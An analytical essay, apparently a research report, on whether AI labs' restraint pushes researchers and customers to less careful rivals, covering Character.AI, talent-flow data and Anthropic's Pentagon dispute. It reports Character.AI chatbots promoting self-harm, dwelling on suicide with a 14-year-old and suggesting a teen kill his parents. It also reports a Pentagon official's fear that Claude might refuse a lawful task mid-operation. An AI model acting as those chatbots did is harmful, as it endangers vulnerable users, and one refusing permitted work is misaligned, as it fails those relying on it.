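Google also lost people who thought it was not careful enough. It forced out Gebru and her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, in a dispute over fairness in its research. Samy Bengio, who had overseen their work, and several other researchers then left for competitors. El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a research scientist, resigned in February 2023 because he thought the company refused to face ethical problems with AI. *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation republished by Insurance Journal, describes these departures.

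### What Character.AI did differently

Character.AI opened to the public in 2022. Users could invent a character, or base one on a real person or fictional character, and talk to it for as long as they liked. Shazeer said the company aimed to "get something out there" and let users decide what it was good for. He reasoned that a medical chatbot would have to be very careful about false information, but that the company could launch an artificial friend quickly because it was entertainment, where making things up was a feature.

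Many users treated it as more than entertainment. Shazeer said on the podcast that some were lonely or troubled and needed someone to talk to, and that one had described a video game character as a new therapist. He called its use for emotional support "terrific". He also said that people who sent a message on a given day spent about two hours on the site. So the company knew by April 2023 that people relied on its chatbots in ways that called for more care than a comic book does.

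Character.AI's moderation was poor. In late 2024, Futurism found popular chatbots on the site that promoted eating disorders and self-harm, and others that simulated real school shootings. Dupré recalled in *OpenAI Just Hired a Guy Accused of Terrible Things* that the site had emailed an account registered to a minor, encouraging the user to return to the school-shooting chatbots.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide that year at 14. According to Tech Justice Law, which represents his parents, a chatbot sent him romantic messages and repeatedly returned to suicide after he raised it, without triggering any meaningful safeguard. Other families later sued in Colorado, New York and Texas. In one suit, the parents of a 17-year-old said a chatbot had encouraged self-harm and suggested that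 killing them would be a reasonable response to limits on screen time. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) blamed deliberate design choices, including humanlike mannerisms, constant validation of children's emotions and a memory for personal details.

Garcia's lawyers argued that Google shared responsibility because the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google". Google replied that the two companies were completely separate and that it had never had a role in designing or managing the start-up's technology, according to Insurance Journal's *Teen’s Suicide Turns Mother Against Google, AI Chatbot Startup* (2025). If the lawyers were right, Google's restraint kept the chatbot from its own users but did not stop the technology from leaving with the people who developed it.

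In October 2025, Character.AI said it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters by November 25. Until then, it limited them to two hours a day, and it introduced age checks. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company cited questions from regulators and said it was going further than its peers. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a good first step but asked how the age checks would work and how the company would help teenagers who had become dependent on its chatbots. Some of those teenagers may have moved to another company's chatbot, so the ban could itself have caused displacement.

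In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's suit and the related cases. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). No court therefore ruled on whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. The founders' statements and the company's moderation failures are better evidence than the settlement that the company was careless.

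### The founders' return and second exit

Google brought both founders back in August 2024, along with other Character.AI staff, in a $2.7 billion deal that also gave it a license to the start-up's technology. Shazeer became a co-leader of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and De Freitas became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Slashdot's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion To Bring Back an AI Genius* reported that the start-up had begun to flounder by then. Character.AI kept its chatbots but stopped developing its own models and switched to openly available ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1. *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders* reported that its investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price at the last funding round.

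Google got the researchers back in less than three years, at great expense, but the chatbots and their young users stayed with the start-up. Other founders also joined large companies. Microsoft hired Suleyman in 2024, and Nvidia has since hired the team behind Essential AI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).

In June 2026, Shazeer left Google again, this time for OpenAI, without giving a public reason. Kahn (2026), in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, doubted that money was the main reason, since Shazeer was already very rich, and noted that current and former employees still described Google as bureaucratic and highly averse to risk. But there are no reports that Google blocked a product this time, and the Future of Life Institute graded OpenAI slightly above Google DeepMind a few weeks later. This second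 move is therefore poor evidence that restraint sends researchers to less careful companies.

### How ChatGPT changed Google's standards

ChatGPT gained more than a million users within five days of its release in November 2022. Pichai declared a "code red", and Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023. According to a New York Times report republished by Khaleej Times, an internal presentation described a "Green Lane" that would push fairness and ethics reviewers to approve products faster. Development teams would also find ways to review their own work, and the company would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. Google prioritized accuracy and safety for its planned chatbot search, but for other products it would try to curb problems such as hateful or dangerous content instead of preventing them.

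Bloomberg reported that in December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told her team that it might have to compromise on products to release them sooner. Products would still need a perfect score on child safety, but 80% or 85% on fairness might be enough, where staff had previously aimed for 99%. In February 2023, an employee posted a message calling Bard, Google's new chatbot, "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 colleagues saw the message. The next month, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled reviewers who had found that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Google then released it as an "experiment".

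Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and warnings. She also argued that previews did not normally go through every step of review. An anonymous former employee rejected that defence in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. Some staff told Bloomberg that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

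Google's restraint on chatbots lasted about three years, from the first refusal in 2020 to Bard's release in March 2023. Pressure from a competitor ended it, and Google then lowered its standards for other products too. In the break-even rule, this raised Google's own risk per unit, *r*₁, a harm of displacement that a count of departing staff would not include.

OpenAI caused this reversal, not Character.AI, and it had been developing language models since before Google first refused to release Meena. Google's caution may have helped OpenAI in another way. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought that OpenAI's technology was not necessarily better than Google's but that two years of public feedback had given it a real advantage. Google had given up such feedback by keeping LaMDA in the laboratory. Yet releasing LaMDA earlier might only have started the race sooner, since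 OpenAI would have had the same reason to respond that Google had in 2022.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI was less careful than Google. Google's analysis found that OpenAI's tools were better than its own at identifying hateful, toxic, sexual and violent content, although OpenAI's figures were self-reported.

### How much was displaced?

Whether Google's refusal did harm overall depends heavily on what Google would have released. Suppose that Character.AI had 5 million users, in line with the "millions" that Wang mentioned in 2023. If Google had put LaMDA into Assistant, with its 500 million users, the displacement rate would be only 0.01, and the refusal would have done harm overall only if Character.AI was more than 100 times as risky per user as Google. If Google had instead offered a demo to a million people, the displacement rate would be 5, and the refusal would have done harm overall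 unless Character.AI was less than a fifth as risky per user.

Both figures are based on the number of users, although someone who talks to an artificial friend for two hours a day is far more exposed than someone who asks Assistant about the weather. Counting hours instead would raise the displacement rate. Both figures also depend on the assumption that Character.AI would not have existed if Google had said yes. If there was an even chance that the founders would have left anyway, both expected rates are half as high.

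Someone else might have built similar chatbots even if the two researchers had stayed at Google. Reuters obtained internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, though Meta said the examples were inaccurate and that it had removed them. If large companies were prepared to offer that to teenagers, the harm families attribute to Character.AI did not depend entirely on the researchers' departure.

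This case is also hard to generalise from because it is well known for its famous founders and terrible outcome. Garcia's suit claimed that Google had judged several of its AI products too dangerous to release, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Estimating how often restraint drives work to less careful companies would require following all the products Google held back, including any whose developers stayed and which nobody else built. Character.AI shows that departing staff can take such work elsewhere with serious consequences, but a single case chosen for its outcome can't show how common this is.

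## Where researchers go when they leave AI labs

Counts of thousands of job moves give broader evidence than the single case of Character.AI. They show that in recent years researchers have moved mostly towards Anthropic, which independent raters rank first for safety. This doesn't refute the claim that restraint shifts talent to less careful rivals, because Anthropic has never paused and attracts people for other reasons, including its rapid growth and the value of its shares. But its reputation for caution hasn't stopped it from recruiting.

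### What the counts show

The venture capital firm SignalFire tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. In its data for 2023 and 2024, engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way (SignalFire, 2025). Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic still employed 80% of its recruits after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

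People write their own LinkedIn profiles, so some of the dates are wrong or missing. A bigger problem is that SignalFire left out xAI and DeepSeek because they were too new, and could not separate Meta's AI researchers from its other employees. The Future of Life Institute gave both xAI and DeepSeek failing grades, so the figures omit two of the rivals most relevant to the displacement claim. The retention rates may also be less reliable than they look. In *Code, culture, and competitive edge*, published three months later, SignalFire (2025) excluded new AI labs from its study of how long engineers stay because it had no long-term data on them.

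Retention doesn't follow the safety rankings closely either. Both the institute and SaferAI rate OpenAI above Google DeepMind, but OpenAI kept far fewer of its recruits. The comparison is loose because the ratings are more recent than the job moves, and OpenAI's staff had just been through the revolt over Altman's dismissal. Still, DeepMind kept almost as many people as Anthropic despite a weaker reputation for safety.

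In a larger study released in August 2026, the British company Zeki Data used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. The study left out managers and executives, so it may have missed some of the senior people whose moves matter most. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

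Zeki also found that, of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. By the institute's grades, 39% moved to a more careful lab and 21% to a less careful one. But OpenAI's grade is only slightly higher than DeepMind's, and without the moves to OpenAI the split is 25% to 21%. The other 40% went elsewhere, in some cases to start-ups that nobody has graded.

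New hiring is just as mixed. Across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires was 49% in 2022–23 but only 18.6% three years later. The biggest gains went to Anthropic, which has the institute's highest grade, and Mistral, which got a failing grade.

### Size and growth

Much of a ratio such as 8 to 1 could come from the sizes of the two companies rather than a strong preference for one of them. Suppose that one firm has 2,000 employees and another has 500, that 10% of the staff leave each firm in a year, and that one leaver in five joins the other firm. The large firm loses 200 people and sends 40 of them to the small one. The small firm loses 50 and sends 10 to the large one. The flow is 4 to 1, even though staff at both firms are equally likely to leave and to choose the other firm.

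In general, the flow ratio is the product of three ratios:

flow ratio = (*N*₁/*N*₂) × (*q*₁/*q*₂) × (*c*₁/*c*₂),

where *N* is a firm's size, *q* is the share of its staff who leave, and *c* is the share of its leavers who choose the other firm. Only *q* and *c* reflect what people want. SignalFire acknowledged that DeepMind's larger and longer-serving staff explained some of the flow to Anthropic, but it does not appear to have adjusted its ratios for size.

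Its retention figures give a rough idea of *q*. Within two years, 33% of OpenAI's recruits had left, compared with 20% of Anthropic's, a ratio of 1.65. If OpenAI was four times as large as Anthropic, size and leaving rates alone would make the flow from OpenAI to Anthropic 4 × 1.65 = 6.6 times the flow in the other direction. OpenAI's leavers would then need to be only about 1.2 times as likely to choose Anthropic as Anthropic's leavers were to choose OpenAI.

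This calculation assumes that both firms are equally easy to join, but a firm with more vacancies should attract more people. According to Zeki, the number of researchers and engineers has grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. At those rates, a lab of 2,000 adds 1,940 people in a year and a lab of 500 adds 760. If leavers chose between the two in proportion to their vacancies, the expected ratio would be about 2.6 to 1 instead of 6.6 to 1, and most of SignalFire's 8 to 1 would remain unexplained. SignalFire's ratio could therefore reflect a strong preference for Anthropic or hardly any, depending on the assumptions.

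Growth distorts Zeki's ratios more directly, because a fast-growing company hires many people for each one it loses. The last column of the table shows what the ratios would be if each lab lost 10% of its staff every year.

| Lab | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Annual growth in research and engineering staff | Hires per departure if 10% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 16.2 |
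| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 10.7 |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 3.7 |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | – | – |

Anthropic would rank first by a wide margin even if people were equally likely to leave all three labs, but the actual gaps are wider. To produce those gaps, about 7% of Anthropic's staff would have to leave each year, compared with 21% of OpenAI's and 27% of DeepMind's. These estimates are crude because they combine average growth since 2022 with ratios for a single year or quarter, but they suggest that people are less inclined to leave Anthropic.

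SignalFire's data also disagree with Zeki's. SignalFire's August 2025 study found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all adding engineers two to three times as fast as they lost them. That is close to Zeki's figure for Meta but far below Zeki's 22 to 1 for Anthropic. SignalFire counted ordinary software engineers and Zeki counted researchers, which may explain part of the difference.

### Shares, science and being ahead

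Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan reasons other than safety for the recent departures: cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public.

Anthropic's shares are a strong attraction. In August 2026, the company was seeking a stock market listing that would value it at $2 trillion, and it had a little over 2,500 employees to share in the gains. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reported that the company had begun asking job candidates what they would do if the stock fell to zero. Amodei was reportedly worried that people in AI were putting money before the mission. The question to candidates suggests that Anthropic does not think safety is the only reason people apply.

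But shares explain moves from Google and Meta better than moves from OpenAI. Google and Meta are already public, so their employees can't expect the same sudden gain from a listing. OpenAI's employees can, yet many still went to Anthropic, perhaps because they expected its shares to rise faster. SignalFire suggested other reasons, including the freedom Anthropic gives its researchers, flexible working, and the popularity of Claude among developers, who often like to work on products they use. Some of this appeal may fade as Anthropic grows. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) found that the frontier labs were coming to resemble the big technology companies they had once hired from.

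Some DeepMind researchers also lost some of the freedom to publish that they had valued. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the lab was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months and requiring several approvals before publication. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributed this account to seven current and former scientists. DeepMind wanted to keep a competitive edge, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The lab said it remained committed to publishing.

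These publication limits had a commercial motive, so they don't count as restraint in the sense used here. They are still informative, because a lab that withheld dangerous findings for safety would also ask its researchers to give up publishing some of their work. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, noted that DeepMind's hiring and retention had worsened around the time the rules became stricter. But DeepMind was also moving people from open-ended science to Gemini. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Thirteen of the 29 researchers who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, have left. The publication rules alone also can't explain why so many of those who left DeepMind chose Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep much of their own work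 secret.

John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. Kahn, writing in Fortune (2026), doubted that Jumper had moved for money and thought he must have seen a better scientific opportunity there. Others may have wanted to join a lab that was winning. By August, Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model had missed three release deadlines, and DeepMind engineers told Fortune (2026) that the company had not focused enough on coding. They did not blame excessive caution. The episode is still a warning for any lab considering a long pause, because if researchers leave labs that fall behind, a lab that loses its lead by pausing could later lose staff, including people who agreed with the decision to stop.

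### Meta's offers

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to regain a place among the leading AI labs by recruiting researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million and, in some cases, pay packages worth several times that. Meta ranks well below all three companies in the institute's index, so its offers partly tested whether money could draw researchers to a less careful lab.

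OpenAI responded by paying bonuses to people it wanted to keep, and in December it stopped making new employees wait before they began to earn their shares. Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would not change anyone's pay to match an outside offer. *Anthropic's Standoff With Pentagon Has Provided Talent War Advantage* (Low, 2026) republished a Wall Street Journal report in which Amodei said that Anthropic had lost two employees to Meta and OpenAI had lost "several dozen".

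If "several dozen" means at least 36, OpenAI lost at least 18 times as many people as Anthropic. Size alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since OpenAI would have needed at least 18 times as many staff for the two rates to be equal. But both figures come from Anthropic's own chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave them at a Morgan Stanley conference. Fortune (2025) reported in August that OpenAI had lost seven or more people, but Meta was still recruiting then. Amodei said that Meta had tried hard to hire from Anthropic too. Nobody has published how many offers Meta made to staff at each lab, so we can't compare how often people refused.

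Refusing Meta's offers was also less of a sacrifice than it looked. *'We Don't Negotiate'* (Shibu, 2025) reported that Anthropic was close to raising money at a $170 billion valuation while it was declining to match those offers. By June 2026, the company was worth $965 billion. Ignoring dilution from new shares, $10 million of stock would have grown to about $57 million in less than a year. Nobody could have been sure of that in 2025, but employees who believed in the company had a financial reason to stay as well as a moral one.

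OpenAI's shares were also rising, and it raised pay, which Anthropic refused to do. Loyalty to Anthropic's mission, leaders or colleagues therefore probably explains part of the difference in staff losses. Amodei said that all of the company's co-founders and almost all of its first 20 employees were still there. The test is weaker evidence about the effect of restraint, because Anthropic wasn't holding back any research its staff wanted to do.

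### Paying for a mission

Economists have measured how much pay people will give up to work for an employer they approve of, though never in an AI lab. In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) ran two experiments on workers who did not know they were being studied.

In the first experiment, Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for small sums. While applicants waited to hear whether they were eligible, some of them read about the company's gifts to charity. All the applicants then named the lowest payment, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute task. Burbano picked the actual payment at random and gave the task only to people who had said they would take that amount, so nobody could gain by exaggerating. Among 434 workers, those who had read about the gifts asked for about 12% less, a difference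 that was only marginally significant. Workers with perfect ratings responded most. They normally wanted about 7 cents more than the others, but gave up about 6 cents of that difference if they had read about the gifts.

In the second experiment, 79 freelancers bid for data-entry work with a real start-up. Those who read a message saying that the start-up wanted to be socially responsible bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average among the others. The gap shrank considerably when Burbano removed the most extreme bids. The message also promised excellent service to customers, and she could not separate the effect of that promise from the effect of the rest of the message.

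For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a data-entry firm and advertised for staff in 12 American cities. More than 1,100 people asked for details, and the researchers randomly varied what they told each person. Describing the firm's work as socially useful increased applications by 24%, while raising the wage from $11 to $15 an hour increased them by 32%. Mentioning the social benefit also attracted people who worked faster and more accurately.

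The largest study, *The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2026), uses records of the whole Swedish private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. It ranks 95 industries by how environmentally sustainable 300 people rated them. Workers in the top fifth of industries earned about 8% less than similar people in the same occupation elsewhere. People who had worked in both kinds of industry earned about 5% less while in the top fifth. Within a single industry, employees of the firms with the best environmental ratings earned about 4% less than their peers. Shorter hours and faster promotion did not explain the gap.

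A 5% or 10% pay discount would help a lab, but it is small compared with Meta's offers. Some of OpenAI's top researchers can earn more than $10 million a year, and 10% of that is $1 million, or 1% of a $100 million signing bonus. If Anthropic's employees turned down such bonuses for the mission alone, they care about it far more than the people in these studies did. They may, since many of them chose the company for its mission, but it is at least as plausible that they stayed because of the value of their shares.

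Burbano's finding about the best workers may matter more than the averages, because a frontier lab depends heavily on a small number of people. Her follow-up survey suggests one reason they responded. Workers who took the charity as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them well tended to accept lower pay. If AI researchers think the same way, a lab that breaks a safety promise could lose some of its appeal even to people who care little about safety. Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in Sweden, where firms paid higher wages in years when bad news damaged their reputation.

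However, a good cause doesn't always improve behaviour. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (List and Momeni, 2017) reports an experiment with more than 3,000 hired workers, in which 20% more of them shirked their main task when the employer advertised its good works. List and Momeni attribute this to "moral licensing", in which people treat one good deed as an excuse for a bad one.

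None of these employers' good works interfered with their employees' jobs. A data-entry clerk enters the same data whether or not the firm gives to charity. Similarly, when a lab refuses a customer, most of its researchers can carry on as before. But a pause takes away the work itself, and a researcher might gladly accept less pay at a lab that turns down weapons contracts but still leave one that stops training models. The studies therefore support the idea that limits on customers and products attract talent, but they are much weaker evidence that limits on research do.

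### Leaving over safety

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues quit OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. According to the Wall Street Journal, they felt that OpenAI was rushing to build a commercial product without making safety a priority. Amodei himself said in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) that he wanted to build a more trusted model.

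Under the strong form of the displacement claim, talent should move from careful labs to careless ones, but here it moved the other way. The critics who left OpenAI to found Anthropic could run their own company more cautiously. Their departure also created another frontier lab, and the added competition made it harder for either company to slow down. Whether AI development became safer overall depends on how much Anthropic has influenced the other labs.

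More safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike, who co-led its team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May, complaining that safety had come second to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, took the move as a sign that Anthropic's commitment to safety was attracting engineers. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on alignment, joined Anthropic in August. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in the same week as Leike and started his own company, Safe Superintelligence, according to Machine Brief. OpenAI reportedly offered some researchers more than $2 million in bonuses, plus at least $20 million in extra shares, not to join him. The best-known researchers who left therefore went to a lab with a stronger safety reputation or to a new one that claimed safety as its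 purpose.

Anthropic has also lost people over safety. Mrinank Sharma, who worked on making its models safer, announced in early February 2026 that he was leaving, partly because the company had decided to change its safety policy. He told colleagues that the world was in peril and that he wanted to study poetry. Because he did not join a rival, his departure counts as zero in the displacement rate, but Anthropic still lost a safety researcher.

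Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that the change moved Anthropic away from the safety-first identity its founders had built it on. If that identity were its main attraction, recruitment should have suffered. Zeki still found that Anthropic was the most popular destination for people leaving DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026. The change came about halfway through that period, and without monthly figures we can't tell whether Anthropic's share was falling. Other events were also helping Anthropic's reputation at the time, including its dispute with the Pentagon and the resignations at OpenAI over that company's military contract.

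In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reported that Korbak was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job.

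In job-move data like SignalFire's or Zeki's, the three dismissed employees would look like people who had chosen to leave. Their dismissals don't show which employer they would have preferred, though they may affect what their colleagues do next. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared the way the company had talked about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety.

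### Do safety researchers respond differently?

The public cases suggest that safety researchers tend to leave when a lab loosens its limits, as Leike and Sharma did, while people who build products or more capable models tend to leave when a lab limits their work, as Shazeer did in 2021. If this is right, a lab that restrains itself would keep its safety team but lose some of the people its rivals most want.

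The statistics can't confirm it, because neither SignalFire nor Zeki separates safety research from other work. Zeki does break down DeepMind's staff by technical field. Specialists in language models and systems that also handle images or sound made up 19.2% of leavers in the year to August 2026 but only 15.6% of joiners. DeepMind was losing ground in the skills that frontier models depend on, and Anthropic was the most common destination for its leavers. At the very least, Anthropic's reputation for safety hasn't put off people with these skills.

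Researchers' public explanations for leaving are also a biased sample, because people who resign over safety have more reason to publicize their motives than people who leave for more money. Departures over safety can also create competitors. Anthropic's founders worried about safety, but they were able to start a rival lab because they knew how to build frontier models.

Labs can slow the loss of staff with contracts. DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers in Britain from joining a rival for six to twelve months after they leave, and pays their normal salaries during that time. This is similar to the paid leave that the forum post on lab pauses recommended. In the earlier example of a three-month pause, a six-month wait would have kept departing staff from helping the rival until after the pause ended. OpenAI and Anthropic could not easily do the same in California, where state law voids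 most such agreements.

Even when safety researchers move to a more careful lab, the field may not become safer. Suppose a rival is twice as risky per unit of activity as the careful lab. Restraint by the careful lab then lowers total risk as long as less than 50% of the work it gives up moves to the rival. If safety researchers leave the rival for the careful lab, making the careful lab 10% less risky and the rival 10% riskier, that threshold falls to 0.9/2.2, or about 41%, so restraint by the careful lab is more likely to raise total risk. The effect would be smaller if the rival had already been ignoring its safety researchers, and Leike's complaint suggests that OpenAI had not been listening to him much by the time he left.

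## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

A customer that one lab turns away can try another. In 2018, after employee protests, Google declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a military project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). Nearly all the work Google gave up probably went to rivals, although nobody has shown that either company did it less carefully than Google would have.

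Google reversed its earlier restraint on military AI in 2025. In spring 2026, it agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. By then, Anthropic had lost its military work because it refused similar terms.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited only mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI attacks targets without a human decision. The fullest account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern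 District of California.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI would make possible in surveillance. Amodei explained in a public statement that AI can combine harmless-looking records of someone's movements, browsing and friendships into a detailed portrait, and can do this for the whole population (Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*). This second objection was mostly about civil liberties, whereas the first was about safety.

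The Pentagon said that it would obey the law and that a supplier had no business adding further limits. It also said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or taking humans out of targeting decisions. In January 2026, after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Anthropic asked Palantir, a defence software company, whether the operation had used Claude. The question alarmed Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic. Claude was then the only AI model cleared for classified work, and Michael feared that it might refuse a task during a future operation, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026). Anthropic called the question routine, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to how the military had used Claude.

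On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. He told its representatives that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from", so the customer itself was making the displacement argument. If Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that might sabotage military systems, or force it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law.

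Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even outside defence. Within hours, OpenAI secured its own agreement for classified work.

### How long it took to replace Claude

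The Pentagon quickly found other suppliers. On May 1, it signed agreements for its classified networks with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, according to the German broadcaster DW. Oracle soon became the eighth, according to Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*. Smaller defence start-ups also benefited. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, found that they were suddenly getting calls from generals and wealthy investors.

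Moving the work took much longer. The military was still using Claude in March to help identify targets in the war on Iran. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements in June. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal only on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

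The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by October 5, more than a month after its own deadline and just over seven months after Trump's order. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a BBC report, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. One was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which grew out of the project Google left in 2018. Google's withdrawal therefore did not keep AI out of Maven, but the project later came to rely on Anthropic, which independent raters rank first for safety.

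Anthropic's share of the classified use of such models fell from nearly all to nothing, so *d* looks close to 1. But not all of its rivals' new military business came from its refusal. xAI had agreed to the Pentagon's terms, including some classified work, before the deadline, and OpenAI was already negotiating. Michael said he wanted several suppliers because "I need redundancy". Anthropic would probably have had to share the classified work by the end of 2026 even if it had accepted the terms.

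### What the rivals agreed to

The terms that Anthropic's rivals accepted differ both in what they prohibit and in how far the company can check.

| Company | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, the terms it wanted to keep | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | None beyond the contract |
| OpenAI, original terms | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, in line with existing law | No independent control of weapons where law or policy requires a human | Cloud access only, with OpenAI's own filters and security-cleared staff |
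| OpenAI, after the March 2 amendment | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Google and xAI | Any lawful use | Any lawful use | – |

Anthropic's limit on weapons would have applied regardless of what the law allowed. OpenAI's applies only where the law or the Pentagon's own policy already requires human control, so its wording adds little to existing rules. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limit. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model installed on the weapon, which cloud access rules out. Restricting access to the cloud gives some protection, but a drone with a reliable data link might not need a model on board.

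OpenAI's original terms on surveillance had a similar weakness. They mostly restated existing law, which Anthropic considered inadequate. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that the terms had "left legitimate questions unanswered". The amendment fixed much of this weakness by prohibiting deliberate tracking of Americans, even with personal data bought from commercial brokers. OpenAI also said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies could not use its services without a new agreement.

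However, the new clause covers only intentional surveillance. One of Anthropic's worries was that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and OpenAI's wording doesn't clearly prohibit that.

OpenAI has the stronger claim on enforcement. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to stop a prohibited use, so its limits depended on the Pentagon following them. OpenAI runs its own filters and says it can verify that nobody crosses its limits. Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff. Outsiders can't check either company's claims about use on a classified network.

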